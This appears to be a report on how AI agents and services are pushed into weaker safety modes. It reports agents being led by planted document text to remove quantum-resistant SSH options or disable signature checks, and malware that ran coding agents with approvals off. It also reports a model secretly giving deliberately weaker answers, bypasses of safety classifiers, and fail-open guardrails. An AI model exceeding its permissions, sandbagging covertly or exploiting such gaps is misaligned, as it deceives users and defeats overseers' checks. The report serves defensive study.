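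Very little of this came from the AI tools. GitGuardian found that they produced the list of files the malware requested on only 95 of 366 targeted systems, or 26%. Wiz found that the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search stopped a similar share of its runs. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. Wiz's sample of about 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets.

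The maintainers stopped using long-lived tokens for publishing and now require a person to approve each release with a second factor. GitHub took down the leaked repositories, but almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. That share fell to about 5% after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

### Planted text and code already on the machine

The Copilot flaw and the Nx malware both led to an agent that did not ask for approval, but the attackers started from very different positions.

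| Condition | Copilot flaw | Nx malware |
|---|---|---|
| The weak mode is still there | Yes | Yes, in all three tools |
| An outsider can influence the choice | Yes, with planted text | Yes, by starting the tool |
| Nothing reliable authenticates the choice | Yes | Mostly, though some Claude runs stopped for lack of prior acceptance |
| The victim does not notice or object | Partly, since the edit was visible | Usually, since the tools ran during an installation |
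| The weak mode is worse in a way the attacker can use | Yes, it let the attacker run commands | Barely, since the malware could already run commands |

An attacker who can only plant text needs the agent to act on it, and the downgrade lets the agent run dangerous commands without the user's approval. Malware running on the machine already has the user's permissions and can read most of the same files itself. The Nx attackers used an AI tool with approvals off as a flexible way to search files. Wiz adds that using AI might help malware avoid detection but also creates more ways for it to fail.

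The Nx case was probably not a downgrade attack. The malware started its own sessions rather than loosening the safety settings of one the victim was using, so there was no stricter mode that the victim and the tool would otherwise have agreed on.

The two attackers also call for different remedies. A vendor can block the first by stopping the agent from changing its own settings. It can do much less about malware that has the user's permissions, so the better fix is to keep the malware off the machine. Still, Wiz found that some Claude Code runs failed because the loosest mode needed an approval that the user had not given. This modest barrier protects people who have never used the mode, much as removing A5/2 from handsets protected customers who had never needed it.

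### Agents that weaken a server's encryption

An attacker can also get an agent to downgrade something other than its own permission mode. Han tested this in *Nothing Breaks* (September 2026) on agents that maintain a server's settings for SSH remote logins.

Current SSH software supports both classical key exchange methods and newer ones designed to resist quantum computers. No existing quantum computer can break the classical methods. But an attacker can record a connection that uses them now and decrypt it if a capable quantum computer is built, just as an attacker could record a GSM call and recover its key later.

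Han gave the agents a routine task and a document containing a compatibility note. The note read like ordinary engineering advice and did not tell the agent to ignore the user or break a rule. Han scored each run with a fixed program that checked the settings the agent had produced. In the tests on real files, the program relied on SSH's own software. The score therefore did not depend on the agent's account of its work or on another model's opinion.

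With OpenAI's gpt-5.1, the agent removed the quantum-resistant option from a simulated configuration in 40 of 40 runs. When given a neutral document of the same length and style, it did so in none of 40. On a real server file, it removed the option in 20 of 20 runs. The agent refused when the attacker made the same request openly.

Han also tested the agent with only an ordinary maintenance ticket and no attacker, a control that most studies of planted text lack. The agent weakened the encryption in 5 of 180 runs, all in tasks about performance. So gpt-5.1 occasionally makes this mistake without an attack, but the note accounts for nearly all of the effect.

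Results varied a lot between models. Google's gemini-2.5-pro removed the option in 19 of 20 runs, even with a filter for planted instructions, while Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 never removed it in 30. But resistance to one kind of harmful change evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In a second experiment, a similar document led claude-sonnet-5 to disable the signature check on software releases in all 20 runs, and it reported the security consequence in 18 of them.

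Defences were just as uneven. The filter missed the note in all 40 of gpt-5.1's runs. A prompt that explicitly prohibited this downgrade stopped it completely, but in 23 of 40 runs the agent still made a different harmful change that the prompt did not mention.

Han distinguishes this from a downgrade attack on a protocol, since neither party to the connection misbehaves. The formal definition of downgrade security supports this distinction. The agent has changed the server's own settings, so the weaker mode is the correct result of the negotiation, and signing the handshake, as TLS 1.3 does, would protect that result.

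The five conditions still describe most of what happens. The software retains the classical methods for old clients, an outsider influences the choice through a document, and nothing verifies the stated reason for the change. The victim is unlikely to notice because the server starts, passes its tests and accepts connections. Since version 10.1, the widely used OpenSSH client has warned about such connections, but the server records nothing. The fifth condition is not yet met, because the attacker gains nothing until a suitable quantum computer exists.

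Checking only the edited file can miss these changes. In a separate test of 16 configurations, six lost protection, and a file check caught two of them. A check that made real connections before and after the change caught all six, although its result could depend on which client it used.

The study shows that agents can be led into this mistake, but it doesn't show that this happens often. The real-file test covered one type of file with 20 runs per condition, and OpenAI had released newer models by the time the study came out. Han also looked for lost signature checks in 9,659 release files that agents had edited in public projects. Only 23 files mentioned a signature check, and none of those had lost it.

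### Settings an agent cannot change

By late 2026, vendors had made it harder for anyone but the user or an administrator to switch an agent to a less restrictive mode. Microsoft's editor can require approval before an agent edits sensitive files, the protection that was missing in the Copilot case. However, Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that automatic approval modes can bypass this check and that it may miss changes made by commands. The check is most useful for keeping a session in a restrictive mode, and helps much less once the session has left it.

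A project's settings file often comes with someone else's code, so as of November 2026 Claude Code doesn't let that file start a session in the reviewed mode or the loosest mode. If the file specifies the loosest mode, the session starts in manual mode. The file can still select the mode that lets Claude Code edit project files freely.

Companies can also lock modes for all their staff. An administrator can turn off Claude Code's reviewed mode, and sessions already using it switch out of it once they receive the new setting. In earlier versions, those sessions stayed in the mode until they ended. Third-party documentation of Anthropic's settings describes a similar lock on the loosest mode. Of all these changes, that lock is the closest to removing A5/2 from phones, because it removes the weak mode instead of restricting access to it. It inconveniences employees who run unattended jobs, and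 it doesn't protect developers who work without an administrator.

Sandboxing reduces the damage if the mode changes anyway. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that approval determines whether an action runs without asking the user, while a sandbox limits what the program it starts can reach. These limits still apply when approval is automatic. However, they do not cover the agent's built-in editing tools, and turning on the sandbox does not block network access by default.

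### Approval by a second model

The other large change was to have a model approve actions instead of a person. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans from August 14, 2026. It argued mainly that people had stopped reading the permission prompts, since they approved 97% of them.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At some point, each tester saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the second model blocked 89% of them. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

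The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Even so, the gap is large enough that the reviewed mode is probably safer for most people. This makes a downgrade harder to define here than in GSM, whose ciphers had a clear order of strength. Whether manual approval is stronger than review by a model depends on how carefully the person reads. The gap also suggests that the Copilot attacker gained less than it first appears, since many developers might have approved the dangerous command anyway.

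For planted text, the loss from a looser mode depends heavily on the model. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026:

| Models and agent | Attacks that succeeded with a second model reviewing | Attacks that succeeded in the loosest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

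In this test, an attacker who forced Claude Code into its loosest mode would have gained almost nothing, while the same change in Codex more than tripled the attack success rate. OpenAI updated Codex's reviewing mode soon afterwards, so the Codex figures may be out of date. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who can keep adjusting an attack might do better against either product.

The second model also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

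## Safety fallbacks to less capable models, 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began using less capable models to answer requests that safety classifiers flag as potentially dangerous. The user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

In GSM, attackers forced the switch to a weaker mode. Here the provider makes the switch on purpose, as a protection, so it isn't a downgrade attack when the system works as intended. But the service now has a standing rule for moving people to a weaker model, and sometimes applies it to people who have done nothing wrong.

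### The case for a weaker answer

The designers argue that the danger comes from capability, so doubtful requests are safer to send to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic's assessments suggest that it could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

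Honest researchers and attackers need help with many of the same tasks, and a request often doesn't reveal the sender's intent. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them. Sophisticated attackers take advantage of this by making dangerous work look routine.

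When a less capable model answers doubtful requests that the system would otherwise refuse, honest researchers still get some help, and people seeking to misuse the system don't get the capability that made the stronger model attractive. Anthropic also argues from timing, since it could either release Fable 5 with a broad, crude classifier or hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise one.

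The fallback mainly helps people whose harmless requests the classifier flags by mistake, since refusing a dangerous request is at least as safe as answering it. Because the fallback makes each mistake less disruptive for the user, the provider can flag more requests and so miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra flagged requests, which are probably harmless, a "safety margin". The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier will usually get an answer to a request that was harmless anyway.

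Safety fallbacks depend on the fallback model being meaningfully less capable of causing harm than the original model. The fallback model must also be safe enough to receive requests that a classifier has marked as suspicious.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its false alarms

OpenAI introduced a safety fallback on February 5, 2026, with its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the system could automatically send requests with elevated cybersecurity risk to GPT-5.2, an earlier and more general model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did so as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests, but OpenAI had no definitive evidence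 that the model could remove the main obstacles to large-scale attacks.

The fallback depends on GPT-5.2 being clearly weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex, but test results were mixed. On OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed 47%. But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that GPT-5.2 succeeded in 100% of its network attack challenges, against 86% for the newer model. GPT-5.2 also scored higher at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with 80% against 72%. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, which may explain part of this. Still, moving a malicious user to GPT-5.2 may not have limited what they could do by much.

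The monitor behind the switch had two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judged how dangerous they were. OpenAI tested the second stage on a deliberately difficult set of examples:

| What the monitor checked | Share of dangerous items it caught (recall) | Share of flagged items that were dangerous (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
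| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the prompts the monitor flagged in this test were not in the dangerous categories. OpenAI accepted this because it wanted to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible.

These figures don't carry over directly to ordinary use. The test set included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases, and most everyday requests are easier to judge. But dangerous requests are also much rarer in everyday use, which pushes precision down. If a fraction p of requests is dangerous, and the monitor catches a fraction r of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, then

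precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor catches 77.8% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. The 1-in-1,000 and 0.5% figures are invented for illustration. Precision would be about 13%, so roughly seven out of eight flagged requests would be harmless.

Users noticed within a week. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on Hacker News, a Pro subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, although the product had shown no notice. The user then verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access, but reported that the switching had come back. This is one person's account, but a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, contains similar complaints. It also quotes a statement,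 apparently from OpenAI, that the company still planned to add notices for rerouted users.

The blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that the notices existed by the end of April. It cites complaints from people flagged during ordinary work, such as tidying up a user interface or preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. It also says that repeated flags could lead the system to send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2. A developer could then get a weaker model for work unrelated to security.

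The monitor also missed attacks, and a fallback can't limit misuse that goes undetected. OpenAI hired testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests. They found six complete ones in 1,375 hours, mostly while testing the monitor with earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it worked on about 78% of the requests in a test set that OpenAI had supplied.

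OpenAI later gave users more say over switching to a weaker model. For GPT-5.6, in June 2026, it described an additional automated check that can delay or block an answer. While users wait, they may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but they can also keep waiting for the model they chose. OpenAI says this check will not silently switch models in Codex. If an account has sent many potentially risky requests, the check can temporarily apply to everything it sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject, so an honest user's harmless requests may also be delayed.

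As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes errors and temporary suspensions for suspicious API activity, but no switch to another model. A suspension can cover a company's entire account if the company hasn't given each user a separate identifier.

### Claude Fable 5 and the size of the gap

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with some safeguards removed, while Fable 5 went to the public with additional classifiers. When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5, and the user got a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one.

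In its launch post, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The company said it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. In biology and chemistry, they flagged most requests, harmless or not.

The capability argument was stronger here than for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing working exploits. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 was answering them. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive tasks, although nobody tried to evade the safeguards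 in that test.

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

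During the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any capability unique to Fable 5, which seems right. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. This fallback does little when Opus 4.8 can perform the same task, so the protection then has to come from that model's own safeguards.

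The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure.

### The safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards made the model give deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, rather than fall back to another model. The model's 319-page system card disclosed that this safeguard applied to requests related to frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models.

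Anthropic's reason also differed from its reason for biology. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service, and the company did not want to speed up developers who might build equally powerful systems with fewer safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would continue using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about people who develop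 AI for medical research. Some AI safety experts who usually sided with the company also criticized the secrecy.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for a refusal.

According to Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find out what sets it off, and a robust safeguard takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower, which the company says allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Routing services face a similar trade-off when they show customers which model answered.

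Even if errors are rare, a hidden error can harm the people it affects. They may build on a bad answer or conclude that their own idea doesn't work. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another product or complain, and complaints help the provider find where its classifier goes wrong. For these reasons, the reversal was probably right, even though an Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

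The change addressed only the objection to secrecy. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. Howard's complaint about concentrated power applies equally to restrictions users can see.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the classifier's false positives in biology. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

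People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology probably noticed the difference most. Professional researchers gained much less, because Fable 5 still fell back to a less capable model on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It has since opened a verification programme that gives approved life science organisations looser safeguards.

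The 85% refers to the number of fallbacks, so it doesn't measure how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how many dangerous requests the classifier misses.

By then the fallback for biology had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. As fallback models get better, a switch takes less capability away from both honest users and misusers, so a provider has to check the capability gap again for every new pair of models.

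### What makes Claude switch models

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have fallbacks of their own. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives these rules:

| Flagged topic | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| A small set of frontier AI development tasks | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
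| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The biology row shows safeguards increasing with capability. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to carry out the long research projects that could lead to significant risk, so it gave Opus 5 roughly the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so it got classifiers similar to Fable 5's. The last row shows that Anthropic doesn't consider a weaker model's answer suitable for every flagged request. When Fable 5 came out, suspected distillation led to a fallback, but the Opus 5 models block such requests completely.

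The classifiers check everything the model reads, including the user's latest message, files, web search results, material from connected services, and the memory that Claude keeps between conversations. Anthropic says that content the user didn't type can trigger a fallback, so a person may ask a harmless question and get a weaker model because of something in a document. Checking only the typed message would avoid this but would miss dangerous material in an attached file.

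After a switch, the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back, which they can do at any time. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, however, the classifier may flag it again. As a result, the less capable model may answer many harmless questions that follow a single borderline one.

Anthropic discloses the switch with a notice to the user and a label on the response naming the model that wrote it. Users have to trust the company that the label is correct, because neither the notice nor the label lets them independently verify which model answered.

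Switching is on by default, and users can turn it off in the settings. If they do, the system fails closed, meaning that the conversation pauses when a classifier flags something, and the user can edit the message or choose to send it to a less capable model. Many people would find the pauses annoying, but someone who relies on the stronger model's judgement, say for a long coding task, may prefer them to a switch they might overlook.

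The off switch doesn't remove the classifiers. Security professionals whose work keeps triggering them can apply to a verification programme, but as of October 2026 it did not include Opus 5.5.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even if the model produced no output, to discourage large-scale attacks on its safeguards. The charges apply to requests blocked for biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract reasoning, where the company says its false-positive rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

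### Different rules on the API

When a classifier declines a request made through the Claude API, the developer gets a refusal by default and has to opt in to fallbacks. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covered six models with such classifiers: Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each refusal has a field for its category, such as cybersecurity or biology, but the field can be empty.

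A developer who wants a fallback can let Anthropic pick the model for each category or name up to three models, which the API tries in order. Naming the models lets the developer use only those it has tested with its own software. The automatic option is simpler, but Anthropic's recommendations can change, and Anthropic doesn't publish the complete list of which model replaces which.

Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the API's built-in fallback. If the requested model is overloaded, reaches a usage limit or has a server error, the API returns the error to the developer instead of switching to another model. An attacker using POODLE could downgrade a browser just by making its connections fail, but making Claude unavailable does not trigger this fallback.

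Anthropic is similarly strict if the fallback model is overloaded. The API returns the original refusal and suggests a model the developer could try directly. Developers can still write their own retry code, which may follow looser rules.

After a switch, the API sends later requests in that conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as they also allow fallbacks. This avoids paying for the same refusal repeatedly, though Anthropic warns that the API may try the original model again at any time.

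Disclosure of a fallback on the API depends partly on the developer. Each response names the model that produced it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. But when the API sends a later request directly to the fallback model, the response has no marker because no model refused on that turn. To detect the fallback, the developer has to check the model's name or the usage record. Users of the developer's product see a notice only if the developer builds one.

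Software that checks only for errors will also miss refusals, because the API returns them as successful responses. This matters most for a security scanner that needs an answer to every question. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallbacks separately. Agents need extra care because one task may involve several model calls, and a fallback setting on the main call doesn't carry over to calls made by the agent's tools.

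### Is the fallback model easier to hijack?

The fallback model appears to be less protected against misuse. In Anthropic's internal test, an automated attacker spent up to 400 turns seeking help with short offensive cybersecurity tasks, starting again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the earlier public models. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cybersecurity requests were the most robust it had tested, ahead of those on Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single-message requests, with or without one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

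A flagged request therefore goes to a model that is easier to jailbreak but can do less harm. The designers' argument still holds if the capability gap between the two models is large. But the fallback model's lower capability doesn't protect a user whose agent an attacker is trying to hijack, because a hijack requires little capability from the model.

The evidence on planted text is more reassuring. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, is about as vulnerable to malicious attacks on agents as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026. Mythos 5 scored between those two models on safety tests for coding and computer use, and it achieved the best result yet recorded on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Switching to Opus 4.8 may therefore somewhat weaken resistance to planted text on that benchmark, but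 there is no sign of a large drop overall.

A newer model isn't always the stronger one. In these results, Mythos 5 did worse than one of its two predecessors on the coding and computer-use tests. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-5.3-Codex followed the company's cybersecurity policy slightly less often than the reasoning version of the older GPT-5.2, although it was more helpful with legitimate requests. A user whom OpenAI moved to GPT-5.2 would therefore have got a slightly more careful model on this measure.

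Protections outside the model can also limit the damage from a downgrade. By default, Codex runs an agent's commands in a sandbox with network access off, whichever model is running. In Trajectory Labs' tests, planted text almost never hijacked Claude Code, even in the loosest permission mode. If a fallback model resists planted text about as well, an attacker would gain little from the switch. But a provider still has to check that its product protections work with the fallback model, since some, like Claude Code's reviewed mode, are unavailable with certain older models.

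Bhatti and Vaddina's estimates suggest that whether a fallback helps or hurts the user depends on the fallback model, so providers should test each one against planted text as well as misuse.

### Could an outsider force the switch?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published accounts of these fallbacks describe no case of an outsider forcing a switch to harm a user. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies don't publish every incident and a user who experienced a forced switch would probably take it for another false positive.

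Two of the five conditions for a working downgrade attack clearly hold for Claude. The service keeps a weaker model available, and material that the user didn't write can influence which model answers. The fourth condition, that the victim doesn't notice or object, is harder to meet in Anthropic's own apps, because they notify users of the switch and let them turn switching off. It is easier to meet in a product built on the API whose developer has turned on fallbacks but doesn't show users which model answered.

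The fifth condition is the most doubtful. In GSM, the weaker cipher let the attacker recover the key to the call. A switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 gives an outsider no access to the conversation, and the available tests suggest only a small change in resistance to planted text. The most likely harm is a worse answer, which could still matter to someone relying on the stronger model to find a mistake in their code or notice a symptom.

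## When a safety check does not run, 2024 to 2026

The fallbacks that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 start when a safety classifier flags a request. Sometimes a classifier returns no result because its server is down, it takes too long, or it is misconfigured. The service must then either continue without the check (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

### Why either choice can be reasonable

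Designers of electric door locks face the same choice when planning for a power cut. A fire exit should unlock so that people can get out, while a bank vault should stay locked.

For an AI service, failing open makes sense if people depend on getting an answer and few requests need blocking. The model has usually had its own safety training, so it will still refuse many harmful requests that reach it unfiltered. Failing closed makes more sense for actions that are hard to undo. If an agent is about to delete a database, for example, the deletion can wait ten minutes until the reviewer is available again.

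Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. The filter doesn't run on 0.1% of requests, chosen at random. These figures are invented.

- If the service fails open, 1,000 requests go through unfiltered, and about one of them is harmful. The filter misses about 100 harmful requests a day anyway, so this adds roughly 1% to the total.
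- If the service fails closed, it rejects the same 1,000 requests, and about 999 of them are harmless.

With these numbers, most operators would choose to fail open, and I think they would be right. But the calculation assumes that failures are unrelated to who sends the request. If someone sending harmful requests can also make the check fail, the filter may catch none of those requests instead of 90%.

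A system that fails open, meaning it keeps running when its safety check does not, has an unprotected mode that no user selects. An attacker can use that mode for a downgrade only if they can make the check fail. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *From Shield to Target*, a study of overloaded guardrails, that a hard cap on a guardrail's output still leaves a choice between skipping the check and stopping the service.

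### What Azure does without its filter

Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft cloud service that runs OpenAI's models for other companies. Its content filter uses classifiers to check prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Optional classifiers check for jailbreaks and for instructions planted in documents.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as of April 2026, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response then includes an error message saying that the content was not filtered. An October 2024 version of the documentation, *Content filtering*, describes the same behaviour. As of June 2026, Microsoft's overview of guardrails for Foundry, its platform for models and agents, doesn't cover checks that fail to run, so it is unclear whether this behaviour has changed since April.

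Customers who want to switch this filter off must apply to Microsoft, which gives full control only to those it approves. During an outage, however, requests from customers who never applied can also go through unfiltered.

Microsoft tells developers to check each response for the error. The error is easy to overlook because the response still has the status code for success, and the field that gives the reason the answer ended holds the same values as when an answer has passed the filter. A developer who tests an application with harmful prompts will see the filter block them, but may never see what happens when the filter does not run.

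The name of the field that holds the error is singular in Microsoft's 2024 documentation and plural in the 2026 version. Microsoft may only have corrected a typing mistake, but software that looks for only one of the names could miss the error.

Microsoft lets the developer decide what the application does when it detects the notice. The application could withhold the answer, try again, run a different filter or show the answer anyway. Many chatbots display text as it arrives, so the user may have read part of an unfiltered answer before the application detects the notice.

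A stricter design would check for evidence that the filter ran, instead of evidence that it didn't. The 2024 documentation describes annotations that give a severity level for each category of harm and state whether the filter blocked anything. An application that shows an answer only when those annotations are present would fail closed, regardless of the error's name. The drawback is that users would get no answer whenever the filter returned no results.

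The notice goes to the developer's software. The person using the application learns nothing unless the developer passes it on.

### Defaults elsewhere

When a check does not run, some other companies' products let the request through by default and others block it. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and answers, and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes how it works with Gemini models as of October 2026. OpenAI's Guardrails is a library of checks that developers can add to their own software, and OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes its two ways of handling errors. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a gateway that sends requests to Amazon's guardrails for checking. The table also includes Claude Code's reviewed mode.

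| Product | Default when the check does not run | How anyone finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI's content filter | Continues | An error inside an otherwise normal response |
| Model Armor with Gemini | Continues | Logs, if the developer has turned them on |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Continues | The default result matches that of a passed check |
| MuleSoft's gateway for Amazon's guardrails | Rejects the request | An error instead of an answer |
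| Claude Code's reviewed mode | Blocks the action | A message to the user |

Google's integration skips Model Armor screening if the service is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region that handles the request. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or answers. Some configuration mistakes, such as the customer's screening template missing from the region, make the request fail instead. This distinction makes some sense, because a customer can fix a missing template but not an outage at Google.

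*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the AI testing toolmaker Promptfoo, warns that a normal response from Gemini doesn't prove that any screening took place. It recommends logging skipped checks separately from clean results. If a team logs both as "no problem found", it can't tell whether the filter found nothing or didn't run.

Even when there is no outage, the integration doesn't support screening prompts that contain documents or uploaded files such as PDFs. Developers who need that have to call Model Armor directly. For anyone worried about text planted in documents, this limit probably matters more than a rare failure.

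If a check can't run, OpenAI's library continues by default and returns the same value as when a check finds nothing. In strict mode, it raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure". This matches how locksmiths use the terms, since a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut, but a developer who doesn't know that usage could easily take "fail-safe" to mean the cautious option.

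OpenAI's example of a failed check is one with an invalid model name. A misspelled name is worse than a temporary outage in one respect, because it would presumably make the check fail on every request until someone noticed, while the library kept returning the result for a passed check. A developer who wants to fail open in production would still benefit from testing in strict mode first, where the mistake should show up on the first request.

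MuleSoft's gateway rejects a request if Amazon's check fails or takes longer than a set time, five seconds by default. Customers can choose to let such requests through. This is the reverse of OpenAI's arrangement, and I think it is the better default for a security product, because customers go without protection only if they have chosen to.

Agents have more reason to fail closed because they act instead of just answering. When the second model that reviews Claude Code's actions can't evaluate one, Claude Code blocks it and tells the user. The cause may be a temporary outage at Anthropic or, as Anthropic notes, a problem on the user's side, such as a cloud account with no access to the reviewing model. The Claude API also returns an error when a model is overloaded.

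OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents the equivalent feature in Codex, doesn't explicitly say whether an action stays blocked after a timeout. It presumably does, since the action still lacks the approval it needed. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

Keeping timeouts and denials apart is sensible, because software that confuses them may treat a check that never ran as a pass, or treat a real denial as a technical failure and try again. Claude Code, which lets companies add their own policy check, used to have a version of the second problem. Earlier versions could re-send a request that this check had denied, sometimes to a fallback model, before showing the user the denial. Current versions don't re-send it, because the denial concerns the content of the request and not the model.

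### Malware written to make scanners refuse

All of the failures above can happen without an attacker. But in 2026, security researchers found malware apparently designed to stop an AI tool from finishing its check.

Security teams increasingly use language models to read suspicious code and explain what it does. The model may refuse to continue if the file also contains a request for something forbidden, such as help with weapons. Attackers put this request in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, so the malware still works.

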